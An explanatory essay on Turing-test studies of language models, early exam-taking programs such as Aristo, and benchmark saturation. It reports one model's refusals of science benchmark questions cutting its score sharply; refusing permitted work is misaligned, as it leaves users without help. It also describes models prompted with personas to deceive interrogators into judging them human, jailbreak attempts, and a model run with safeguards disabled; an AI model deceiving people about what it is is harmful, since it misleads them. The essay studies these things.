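Jones and Bergen ran a third study, with 205 Prolific users and fifteen-minute games, to find out whether five minutes was too short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers gave the same persona to GPT-5. It won 89 of 150 games, or 59%, while LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's result is a little over two standard errors above chance. That is much weaker evidence that interrogators preferred the machine to the person, but they clearly hadn't learned to spot it.

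The fall from 73% to 59% could be due to the different model or to the extra time. LLaMa provides a better test of the extra time's effect, because the model, the persona and the recruitment website all stayed the same. Its win rate among Prolific users fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the longer ones. With this number of games, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, but the evidence is weak.

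### The same model in a different style

The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Both versions of the model faced interrogators from the same two groups, and only the model's instructions differed. Telling GPT-4.5 to be introverted and use slang is much more likely to have changed its style than its intelligence. Without the persona, it probably wrote in a way that interrogators associated with chatbots, and it did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program that looks for key words. A low win rate is therefore very poor evidence that a machine lacks ability.

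A high win rate may be better evidence. Jones and Bergen argue that a model can fail for superficial reasons but can't win through style alone, since it has to seem more human than a real person in at least half of its games. This is partly convincing, because using slang appropriately, sticking to a life story and answering unexpected remarks all require a good command of conversation. But the experiment doesn't show how much ability a model needs, because Jones and Bergen didn't give the same persona to a much weaker language model. They didn't give it to the human witnesses either, and they acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

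Jones and Bergen also defend the persona prompt by arguing that every AI system needs some form of instruction, and that a language model with no prompt would admit to being an AI. That is true, but they chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. Although they tested it on new participants, so it wasn't just a lucky choice, the win rate still partly reflects their skill in working out what kind of person would be convincing.

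*Cultural Competence in Context*, the Finnish study, reduced the researchers' role by having GPT-5.2 write the persona. The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The resulting prompt described a Finnish student or employee aged 18 to 35 who was used to typing quickly on a phone. The witness was meant to seem like an ordinary person, not an intelligent or helpful one, and could forget details, dodge questions and be a little inconsistent.

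Thirty-six people then played in Finnish with no time limit, in games that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Seventeen identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. The researchers had expected Finns to do better than the Americans in earlier studies, partly because models learn from much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language.

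Jones and Bergen had concluded from their experiment that even very capable models can't easily work out for themselves how to seem human. The Finnish result suggests that newer models can. It is weaker evidence that people can't detect the model, because the researchers counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. With only 36 games, the model would still have passed if 23 judges had been right. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer so that it could match it, which removed a possible clue.

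### What interrogators ask

Turing imagined an interrogator who asked about sonnets, chess and sums. In 61% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators made small talk, asking about things like the witness's job or daily activities. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Interrogators were right most often when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions. Few of them did this, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least successful approaches, perhaps because models have learned from a lot of writing about what it is like to be in love or feel the wind.

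When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style, such as a typing error, or how smoothly the conversation went. Some of the most accurate verdicts were based on what a witness didn't know. One interrogator picked a witness as the human for not knowing "something that any AI should know", though the same gap in knowledge would have lost the witness a mark on an exam.

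The interrogators' ideas about chatbots also help explain how ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, could do as well as GPT-4o. Many of those who chose ELIZA as the human did so because they thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, not because it seemed more intelligent than the other witness.

In Finland, attention to style made the judges less accurate. In 23 exchanges, a judge cited colloquial language as a sign of a human author. The judge was right in only 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In one exchange, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness wrote in casual Finnish, with a comma missing, that it was best not to stress about what other people think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge took the casual answer for the human's because of the missing comma and the word forms, and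 did not mention the advice.

Judging two witnesses side by side doesn't protect against this kind of mistake, because the belief that machines can't write casually helps only the machine. As people learn that models can write casually, the same model could start to lose more games.

### One mistake in 37 games

Temtsin and colleagues argue that no earlier experiment with a language model had followed Turing's instructions, partly because they all limited the time. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they put the interrogator and the human witness in separate rooms and let the interrogator decide when to stop. The interrogator used a separate laptop for each conversation and, at the end, stuck a "COMPUTER" or "HUMAN" label on each laptop. Nobody took part more than once, and the researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments because Turing hadn't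 wanted experts.

The machine witness, GPT-4-Turbo, fooled the interrogator in one of 37 games. Interrogators who were guessing would do that well less than once in three billion such experiments.

Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 games between a man and a woman, which Copeland's scoring rule requires. The interrogators identified the players correctly in 16 of them, so the men fooled them 57% of the time. Under Copeland's rule, this would set a higher threshold for the machine than winning half its games. GPT-4.5's 73% would be well above it, and GPT-5's 59% just above it. But with so few games, the threshold could be about 16 points higher or lower, and the American interrogators might have found the men easier or harder to spot.

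Temtsin and colleagues suggest that time limits may explain why other models passed, but their own interrogators took a median of 12 minutes to decide, and GPT-5 and LLaMa each won more than half of their games when interrogators had 15 minutes. In the Canterbury experiment, game length had no significant effect on accuracy. Temtsin and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which interrogators had seven minutes and still picked out ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten.

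The Finnish games had no time limit either, but judges typically asked only five questions, partly because they were answering someone else's questions at the same time. A game's length in minutes is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly the judge questioned the witnesses.

The model and its prompt are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and its prompt told it to play a student at the university but also to use formal language, write no more than two sentences and make frequent grammatical errors. Formal prose full of mistakes is an odd way for a student to chat, and almost the opposite of the slang that worked for GPT-4.5. In an earlier two-party test by Jones, Bergen and two colleagues, the closely related GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time with a prompt that made it young, sassy and bad at maths. This suggests that the prompt matters, although two-party results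 are hard to compare with three-party ones.

The Canterbury and San Diego experiments used different models, prompts and time limits, so comparing them can't show which of these caused the different results. The Canterbury experiment does show that a fluent language model can fail badly at the imitation game. Temtsin and colleagues say their result may apply to other language models, but that now looks doubtful, since GPT-5.2 passed in Finland without a time limit.

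### Judges who can't ask questions

Another recent study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. In most tests, the judge couldn't ask questions and had to decide whether a finished response or conversation came from a person or a machine. Some tests used picture captions, word associations or conversations. Others used vision tasks, such as naming the main colour in a picture or predicting where people's eyes would move as they looked at it.

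The 2025 preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* reports that judges who read conversations recognized the human side as human 66% of the time, but the machine side as a machine only 47% of the time. Their average accuracy was about 57%, not much better than guessing.

Judges did far better when they could ask questions. In a live version with a human and GPT-3.5-Turbo as witnesses, they were right every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the model could reveal that it was a machine by refusing to answer a question on the grounds that it was an AI program. Such a refusal results from how the model was trained and doesn't show that it couldn't hold a conversation. When the researchers used LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, the judges made mistakes, though they got better at detecting the machine as the conversations grew longer. This supports the argument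 that an interrogator can learn more by choosing the next question than by reading a fixed set of answers.

The study also provides evidence that the best imitators aren't always the most capable models. The captioning model GIT scored higher than another, BLIP, on standard measures of caption quality, but BLIP was better at passing as human. BlenderBot, an older chatbot from Meta, was a slightly better imitator than ChatGPT-3.5. Judges took BlenderBot for human in 67% of cases when it talked to another machine, but recognized conversations between two people as human in only 64%.

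Software may be able to detect a machine even when people can't. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples recognized 83% of the machine-written captions without seeing the pictures, while human judges recognized 46%. BlenderBot was the hardest chatbot for people to detect but the easiest for the classifier.

The classifiers had an advantage, because most of the human judges had received no training. Judges who were told after each practice attempt whether they had been right improved only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance. A group of 33 AI experts recognized machine-written language more often than other people did, but in Jones and Bergen's games, people who knew more about language models were no more accurate. Chatbots have also done poorly as judges. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports that seven of them identified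 only three AI participants across 98 tests.

### What a pass shows

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* concludes from GPT-4.5's success that the Turing test, at least as first conceived, can now be considered passed, but treats this as only one piece of evidence about intelligence. That conclusion seems right for a short game with ordinary interrogators and a 50% pass mark. GPT-4.5 won more than twice as often as Turing had predicted a machine would by 2000. Temtsin and colleagues can fairly object that Turing set no time limit and named a different benchmark. But he left so much else unspecified that they also had to choose many details of their own experiment, including the prompt, which may have decided the result.

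Another view is that success depends on how easily judges are fooled. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the imitation game "a test of the gullibility of the observer". But Jones and Bergen's interrogators weren't always fooled, and they spotted ELIZA in 77% of the five-minute games and 83% of the longer ones. Many of the documented mistakes came from outdated beliefs about how chatbots write.

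Jones and Bergen suggest that the game measures how humanlike a machine seems, or whether it can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. It also measures how well a machine can deceive. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". This interpretation fits the evidence best because it explains why changing the persona mattered so much and why ignorance made a witness more convincing.

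A pass is still some evidence of intelligence. GPT-5 and LLaMa kept up unscripted conversations for fifteen minutes, typically responding to eleven messages from the interrogator, which ELIZA couldn't do convincingly. But Dennett's argument that a winning machine must have many abilities nobody had checked depends on the interrogator asking hard questions. In 88% of the five-minute games, the interrogator asked nothing that tested knowledge or reasoning. These wins are therefore very weak evidence of the abilities that a science exam is meant to test.

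### Separating the explanations

One experiment could separate the effects of the model, the prompt and the time limit. Researchers would recruit all the players from the same group and randomly assign each game an older or a newer model, the formal Canterbury prompt or the slang persona, and a five-minute limit or none. If time limits explain the earlier passes, the models should win far less often in the unlimited games with either prompt. If style explains them, even the older model should do well with the slang persona, and the newer one should do badly with the formal prompt.

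About 170 games on each side of a comparison would usually be enough to detect a difference between win rates of 50% and 65%. Using models that anyone can download, such as LLaMa, would help because other researchers couldn't repeat the experiment if a company withdrew its model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

To find out what a win shows about intelligence, researchers would need to change the test further. They could give the same persona to a much weaker language model. If it won almost as often as a strong one, the test would mostly be measuring style. They could also tell some interrogators to probe the witnesses' understanding with follow-up questions, and pay them for correct verdicts. Jones and Bergen also propose payment, along with expert interrogators and practice with feedback.

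The simplest addition would be to ask interrogators which witness seemed more intelligent. If they often named one witness as the more intelligent and the other as the human, the machine's win rate wouldn't measure its intelligence, even by the interrogators' own judgement.

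## How the first exam-taking programs earned their scores

Interrogators in the imitation game rarely test a machine's knowledge of science, which was the main focus of the engineers who built the first exam-taking programs. Between 2014 and 2019, the Allen Institute raised the score of its program Aristo on eighth-grade science questions from about 36% to more than 90%. Clark and Etzioni had argued that doing very well on such exams required solving hard problems of language understanding and world modelling. Whether they were right depends on how the programs chose their answers.

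### Chemistry entered by hand

Aristo grew out of Project Halo, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded through his company Vulcan. Allen wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge and answer questions about it. In a pilot that began in 2003, three teams had four months to build programs that could answer questions from Advanced Placement chemistry, a course American high-school students take for college credit. The pilot covered 70 pages of a textbook, which the teams translated by hand into logical rules at a cost of about $10,000 a page.

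Vulcan then ran the programs on a new exam of 100 questions. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations gave the programs no extra help. Three chemistry professors marked the programs' answers and explanations. Most of the overall marks for correctness were above 40%, which is worth about 3 on the exam's five-point scale. Human candidates averaged 2.82.

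These programs reasoned in one sense, since they deduced their answers from written rules. They could also show their working, though one produced some explanations more than 16 pages long. But all three failed badly when asked for the difference between the 3 in HNO₃, which counts the oxygen atoms in a molecule, and a 3 written in front of the formula, which counts molecules. They had the relevant facts but no method for working out how two things differ.

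People had done all the reading for the programs, so the programs' marks weren't comparable with a student's. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, call this a significant caveat. A larger project gave experts tools for entering knowledge quickly, but its system still couldn't handle questions in ordinary English. When Allen's new institute relaunched the work as Aristo in 2013, the team went back to elementary science and required the program to take questions exactly as written.

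### The robot that applied to the University of Tokyo

In 2011, Japan's National Institute of Informatics began a more ambitious project, called the Todai Robot after the University of Tokyo's short name. Its targets were a high score on the national admissions test by 2016 and a pass in the university's own entrance exam in 2021, according to NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013).

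In November 2016, the program scored 525 out of 950 on a mock version of the national test, according to DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job After Failing University Entrance* (2016). The university required at least 80%, or 760 points. The program had gained 14 points since 2015, but the human candidates had improved more, so its relative standing slipped slightly. Its standard score was 57.1, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so it did better than about three quarters of the candidates.

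The team abandoned the attempt that month. The Japan Times (2016) quotes the project's director, Noriko Arai, as saying that AI was not good at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". Yet the program had beaten most of the candidates. Ryan General reports in NextShark that Arai found this alarming because she thought the program had answered correctly without understanding anything, and believed many children also take in facts without understanding them. If she is right, a good exam result is weaker evidence of understanding than teachers suppose, for children as well as for programs.

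The Todai Robot also had help. Clark and colleagues note that researchers changed or annotated some of the questions before giving them to the programs.

### Science and geometry in 2016

Aristo's 2016 averages of 75%, 63% and 41% for the three grades were all on New York's exams. Clark and Etzioni report that it scored only 65% on fourth-grade questions from several states. Davis had warned that New York sets very similar questions from one year to the next, so a program that learns from old papers may get an unrealistically high score on a new one. The drop from 75% is consistent with this, though the other states' questions may have been harder.

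The institute's geometry program, GeoS, scored 49% on official SAT questions and 61% on similar practice questions. *A Survey of Question Answering for Math and Science Problem* (Bhattacharya, 2017) explains how it worked. GeoS first identified the lines and circles in the diagram by looking for a set of shapes that covered as much of the drawing as possible and agreed with the text. It then turned the question into logical statements. For the problem about the chord BD, two of these statements were that AC is a diameter and that AC is perpendicular to BD. A solver then looked for the answer that fitted all the statements.

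A similar program for story problems, AlgeS, solved just over 70% of those that translate into a single equation. Another, Euclid, attempted SAT algebra questions that don't mention the real world, such as finding the largest prime below 100. Clark and colleagues report that 91% of the answers it gave were correct, but it solved only 43% of the questions.

Bhattacharya concluded that AI still had "a long way to go" before it could pass such tests. He thought the poor results might mean that learning from data wouldn't be enough by itself.

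### What a search engine can score

The Allen AI Science Challenge, which ran from October 2015 to February 2016, showed how far engineers could get with text search. Of the 780 teams that took part, 170 submitted a final program. The teams received the test questions a week before the deadline. To prevent anyone from answering them by hand, the organizers mixed the 2,583 real questions with 18,715 artificial ones, which made the test about eight times as long. They also required the winners to hand over their code.

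Schoenick and colleagues set a baseline by running an ordinary search engine on Wikipedia. In Aristo's version of this method, the program joins the question to one of the options and searches for the combined text. The search engine finds and scores the best-matching sentence, which must share at least one significant word with the question and one with the option. The program repeats this for every option and picks the one with the highest score.

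One exam question asks whether infections may be caused by mutations, microorganisms, toxic substances or climate changes. The program Aristo has a 280-gigabyte collection of text, mostly from the web, that includes a sentence about products contaminated with microorganisms causing infection. Its search engine finds that sentence, and Aristo answers correctly without understanding what an infection is.

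The Wikipedia baseline scored 40.7%, the expected score for a candidate who knew 21% of the answers and guessed the rest. The winner, Chaim Linhart, scored 59.31%, equivalent to knowing 46%. His program combined 15 statistical models and searched study guides, quiz websites and open textbooks as well as Wikipedia. He estimated that search alone could reach 55%, and he credited much of his success to choosing the texts carefully.

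The rest of Linhart's score came from the form of the questions. His program used features such as the length of each option and whether the options were numbers or included "none of the above". About four points of the winning score therefore came from the habits of exam writers rather than from knowledge of science.

The next two teams scored 58.34% and 58.26%, also mainly by searching text. All three winners said that scoring 80% or more would take deeper reasoning about what the questions meant. Their programs had all wrongly answered a question about how a star's distance from Earth affects its apparent brightness. The options used nearly the same words, with "increases" and "decreases" in different places, so a search engine had little basis for choosing among them.

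### Aristo's eight solvers

By 2019, Aristo consisted of eight "solvers", which scored the answer options separately, and another component combined the results. Three of the solvers relied on search and word statistics. One of these measured how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance. It calculated the strength of the link between words *x* and *y* as log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))], where *p*(*x*) is the probability that *x* appears in a ten-word stretch of text and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that both words do.

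Suppose "infection" appears in one stretch of text in 1,000 and "microorganism" in one in 2,000. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in one stretch in two million. If they appear together in one in 20,000, that is 100 times as often as expected, and the solver records the logarithm of 100. It averages these logarithms over every pairing of a word or short phrase in the question with one in the option, then chooses the option with the highest average.

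Three other solvers were designed to reason. One searched 263,000 short facts that software had extracted from text, such as "the Moon reflects light", for the set that best connected the question to an option. Another assessed whether the sentences it had retrieved implied an option. The third answered questions about how more or less of one thing affects another, using 50,000 statements such as that a sunscreen with a higher protection factor protects skin for longer. This solver made little difference to the score because few exam questions are of this kind.

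The last two solvers used the language models BERT and RoBERTa. BERT had learned to predict missing words in Wikipedia and about 10,000 books, and RoBERTa was an improved version trained on much more text. Aristo's engineers trained both further, first on reading-comprehension questions from exams and then on science questions.

For each answer option, a language-model solver gives the model a single text containing some retrieved sentences, the question and the option, and the model produces a number. To turn these numbers into probabilities, the solver raises *e* to the power of each and divides each result by the total. If the numbers are 3, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the probabilities are about 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. During training, engineers adjust the model to make the right option more probable. In the exam, the solver picks the most probable option.

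The model therefore only has to score the right option higher than the others, without writing an answer or deciding whether any option is true. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this may let a program answer correctly with weaker evidence.

Aristo scored 73% on eighth-grade questions before it used large language models and 91.6% with them, which cut its wrong answers by about two thirds. The two language-model solvers dominated the combined result, so the methods that reasoned explicitly from stored facts contributed little to the higher score.

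Aristo also scored 89.9% on the fourth-grade questions and 83.5% on the twelfth-grade ones, a gap of about six points, compared with 34 in 2016. One argument for exams was that they get harder in steps, which lets researchers see gradual progress, but most of the difference in difficulty between grades had now disappeared for Aristo.

### Nine out of ten on a quarter of the exam

Aristo answered 109 of the 119 questions in the eighth-grade test set correctly, or 91.6%. With so few questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, and correcting for guessing lowers the score to about 89%. The score is still high after allowing for both, and Aristo averaged 93.3% on the eighth-grade exams for 2017 to 2019, which weren't in the data its engineers had used. Those exams are a good check on whether a program fits one set of questions too closely, but a weaker check on Davis's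 worry, since a new exam may still resemble the old ones.

Aristo's score covers only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam's questions. The rest involve a diagram, a written answer or both. If each question carried equal weight, Aristo's correct answers would be worth about 23% of the whole exam. New York expects 65% on the exam and laboratory work combined.

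The press coverage didn't make clear that the exam was multiple-choice. Curmudgucation's *AI Pokes Another Hole In Standardized Testing* (2019) quotes a New York Times headline that called the result a breakthrough and described it as "Passing an 8th-Grade Science Test". The Allen Institute (AI2, 2019) did specify a multiple-choice exam in its September newsletter. But it also described the result as the conclusion of its work on school science exams and said the team would move on to machine reasoning, although the diagrams and written answers were still unsolved.

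### Checking for shortcuts

A program can do well on multiple-choice questions if it can recognize the wrong options without reading the question, as several researchers had found with other sets of questions. Clark and colleagues tested for this by training a version of Aristo that was given only the options. It scored 38% across all their test questions, 13 points better than guessing. The options therefore contained some clues, but far too few to explain a score of 90%.

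The researchers also added four wrong options to each question, chosen because they fooled Aristo. Even after further training on questions like these, Aristo scored about ten points lower. Having more options makes lucky guesses rarer, but for a program that scores 80% or 90% with four options, this should lower the score by only two or three points. The rest of the drop suggests that Aristo knew the material less well than its earlier scores implied, since a pupil who knows that the answer is "microorganisms" shouldn't be much troubled by four more wrong answers.

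Another set of tests looked for particular skills that a reader needs. Aristo had no training on these tests, which produced very uneven results:

| Skill | Aristo's score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding who is "not tall" | 94% | 25% |
| Finding who has two properties | 98% | 25% |
| Finding who has five properties | 80% | 25% |
| Answering both a question and its reversed version | 67% | 25% |
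| Telling whether an event happened | 67% | 33% |
| Counting the objects someone is holding | 6% | 25% |

Some of these scores are better evidence of understanding than others. A program can find the person who is big and blue by counting how many words in the question match the text's description of each person, so a high score on that task is weak evidence. The negation test is better because the program has to notice the "not" and choose the person whose description doesn't match.

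Aristo's most informative result was its score of 67% on pairs of reversed questions. A typical pair asks which human activity is likely to have a negative effect on global stability, and then which is likely to have a positive one. Aristo earned a point only if it answered both correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and a program that ignored the changed word would score zero because it would give the same answer twice. The result is strong evidence that Aristo was sensitive to the direction of a change, at least much of the time.

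Aristo did the same with the question about how city administrators can encourage people to save energy. It correctly chose lowering bus and subway fares over lowering parking fees or making gasoline cheaper. When the researchers changed the options to raise the fares and make gasoline more expensive, Aristo switched to the gasoline option. "Bus" and "subway" are just as closely associated with saving energy in both versions, so word association alone wouldn't explain the switch.

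Aristo scored worse than guessing on the counting questions because it kept choosing "three", which was rarely right. In one question, Daniel picks up a football, drops it and then gets the milk, and any child who can take a science exam knows that he is now holding one thing.

### What Aristo got wrong

To see why the RoBERTa solver failed, the researchers examined 30 of its 248 wrong answers on a separate set of questions. In 17 of the 30, it had found no sentence that supported the right option. One of these questions asked for a difference between an eagle and a pelican, and nothing in Aristo's text compared the two birds. A pupil could think about how each bird catches its food, but Aristo could not split the question into two.

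The solver had found good support for the right option and still chosen a different one in only four cases. Aristo was in effect taking an open-book exam with an enormous book, and it usually went wrong when it didn't find good support there for the right answer.

Eight of the mistakes were on questions that depended on a situation described in the question. In one, a student grows samples of a fungus with the same amounts of light and agar (the jelly they grow on) but different amounts of garlic. The question asks for the independent variable, which is what the student deliberately changes. Aristo chose the amount of growth. The question is very similar to the one about the two plants and the sunny window, which even Davis had approved of. A program could evidently score around 90% without being reliable on questions of this kind.

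Another question was how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth, with 7, 30, 90 and 365 days as the options. Aristo had retrieved several sentences that gave the figure as 27.3 days, but it chose 365. A pupil who had just read those sentences would be very unlikely to make that mistake.

### What counts as "surface"

One of Davis's two predictions about programs that take science exams was that they could pass with very little basic knowledge of the world. Aristo's results support this, at least for the part of the exam it took. It scored over 90% on that part but couldn't count objects or recognize that 27.3 is about 30.

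He also predicted that exam questions couldn't be solved "using statistics over surface features" and would almost certainly require major advances in knowledge representation and reasoning. The winners of the 2016 competition expected that a program would need similar advances to score 80% or more. Whether these predictions were right depends on how "surface features" are defined.

The prediction was correct if surface features include which words appear together and how long each option is. Programs that used such features reached 59% in the competition, and Aristo scored no higher than 73% even with its reasoning solvers. The institute had also compiled a harder set of questions that both a search program and a word-association program had answered wrongly. Aristo scored 64.3% on those, so its language models must have been doing something the older methods couldn't.

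But Davis and the winners seem to have expected that engineers would need to build in an explicit way of representing facts and reasoning from them. If "surface statistics" covers anything a program learns by predicting words in text, the prediction was wrong, because BERT and RoBERTa learned that way. Clark and Etzioni had thought a "startling result" possible, in which existing data-driven methods would succeed with more data and computing power. On this reading, that result largely came true for this part of the exam within four years. The models were new, though, so the improvement took more than feeding extra text to the programs of 2016.

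In 2014, AI researchers who called for better knowledge representation generally meant facts and rules that people could read, as in Project Halo. A language model may build its own representation of meaning, but treating that as the advance Davis had in mind stretches the prediction.

The remaining disagreement is about what the language models had learned. Clark and colleagues think they used "*some* form of reasoning", though not the step-by-step handling of symbols that the word used to suggest. They also mention that Aristo could do the skill tests almost perfectly if they trained it on similar questions. Defenders can take this as evidence that the model was able to learn the skills, while sceptics can reply that it had merely learned another kind of question. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that language models' apparent understanding of language doesn't mean they understand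 it as people do, and points to their "unhumanlike failures".

The reversed questions could help make this dispute more precise because they test whether a program changes its answer when the meaning changes. Aristo failed on a third of the pairs, but some of those failures may have come from missing facts, since a program that doesn't know the answer to the original question will probably get the reversed one wrong too. Researchers could set those failures aside by counting only the pairs in which Aristo got the original question right. If it nearly always changed its answer correctly on those pairs, it would be hard to call what it had learned a surface feature in any ordinary sense.

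## What language models score, and what is left to measure

By 2019, school grade levels were no longer of much use for measuring Aristo's progress. Researchers have since moved on to university questions, and then to questions only a few specialists can answer. Language models have reached high scores on most of these too, usually within a few years.

### Scores since 2020

In 2020, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, which has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 44%, about what it would get by knowing a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest. In 2021 they released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. Programs had to produce their own answers, and the best one solved about 7%.

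Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI tested it on dozens of exams written for people. It scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT and 4 out of 5 in Advanced Placement chemistry, where Project Halo's hand-built programs had earned about a 3.

GPT-4 scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, an American mathematics competition for pupils up to the twelfth grade, but only 30 on the AMC 10, which is easier and meant for younger pupils. A blank AMC 10 paper earns 37.5, because pupils get 1.5 points for each of the 25 questions they leave unanswered. Luck may explain part of the gap, since the papers are short, but a paper that is easier for pupils needn't be easier for a language model.

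Once models passed 90% on MMLU, researchers could no longer learn much about the best of them from it. That is why the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) created Humanity's Last Exam, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam covers many subjects at the level of a specialist. GPQA, from 2023, has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Researchers mostly use its "Diamond" set, the questions on which specialists agreed. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, created FrontierMath. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days.

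The table shows how far scores have risen on each test. Most of the 2026 results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a September announcement that also lists rival companies' models. The early FrontierMath figure comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

| Exam | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% (GPT-3, 2020) | 86% (GPT-4, 2023) |
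| MATH | 7% (2021) | 95% (OpenAI's o1, 2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | under 10% (Claude Opus 4.5, early 2026) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (o1, early 2025) | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, 2026) |

The last row overstates the models' own improvement, because Claude Fable 5.1 could use tools and o1 could not.

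### An entrance exam in a few minutes

Results on new exams are especially useful because the questions cannot have been in any model's training data. South Korean pupils sat the College Scholastic Ability Test on November 19, 2026, and the next day the Korea Times published a trial of three AI tools on it. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) covers 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions. Pupils answer fewer mathematics questions than the tools did, because they choose one of three elective parts and the tools took all three.

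A paid version of Claude, Opus 5.5, answered all 74 questions correctly in less than five minutes, by its own estimate. The free version of Perplexity got 71 right. It made one mistake in geometry and skipped two questions because it couldn't read a chart and a graph in the files. The free version of ChatGPT got all the English questions right but only 32 of the mathematics questions.

This journalist's trial was not a controlled experiment. The settings differed, the times were approximate, and Claude wrote code to check two of its probability answers, which pupils can't do. But Claude took the questions as written, including diagrams, which Aristo never managed. The formulas came through as garbled text, so Claude turned the pages into images and read those.

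ChatGPT's lower score is harder to interpret. ChatGPT marked 12 mathematics answers as unconfirmed and got 32 of the other 34 right, so the shortfall may be due as much to how the free version handled the task as to its mathematical ability.

The exam had probably stopped measuring progress in mathematics before this trial. A laboratory at Chungnam National University found that year-old AI technology could get full marks on the mathematics section of the previous exam, according to *AI가 만점 받는 시험평가 방식 전면개편해야* (박, 2026), a report in South Korea's Electronic Times.

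Much the same has happened at the top of school mathematics. AFP reported in July 2026 that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced scores of 100% for their AI systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write proofs. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The contest can't show which of the two systems is better, though it can still rank the other 659 contestants.

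### The last two percent

A test is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

A saturated exam can make very different models look alike. 서 (2026) reports in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* that researchers at Seoul National University gave Korean and foreign models 9,396 questions in Korean. On basic science, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 99.12% and the best Korean model 95.41%. On common sense and reasoning from context, the same Claude model scored 93.37%, while no Korean model scored above 69.77%. Davis had complained that examiners leave out questions much like the ones that separated these models best.

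When systems score near 100%, errors in the answer key can let a less accurate system outscore a more accurate one. Suppose two systems take an exam of 1,000 questions, and the key is wrong on 12 of them. Both systems answer 980 of the other 988 correctly. The first also answers the 12 with wrong keys correctly, but is marked wrong on each and scores 98%. The second gives the key's wrong answer to ten of the 12 and scores 99%.

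An answer key with 12 errors per 1,000 questions is realistic. *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions. The key was wrong on 63 of the 69 disputed questions, or about 1.2% of the whole set, so a machine that answered every question correctly would have scored at most 98.8%. The real ceiling may be lower, because a mistake that the models share with the key may never cause a dispute. Adding questions reduces the effect of luck, but it raises the ceiling only if the new questions have a better key.

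How researchers run an exam also affects the score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests in which the same model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on settings such as how much randomness the software allowed in its answers. The six models in OpenAI's September table all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on that exam. Settings probably matter less near the ceiling, where scores have less room to move. But the Diamond set has only 198 questions, so the best and worst of these models are only about seven questions apart.

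Refusals can affect scores much more. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that stop it answering some science questions. In tests by the company Vals AI, it scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when an older Claude model answered the questions it refused. Counting the refusals as mistakes cut the score to 55.56%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026). Schools offer little precedent for marking such refusals, since the model may well know the answers.

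### Harder exams and harder marking

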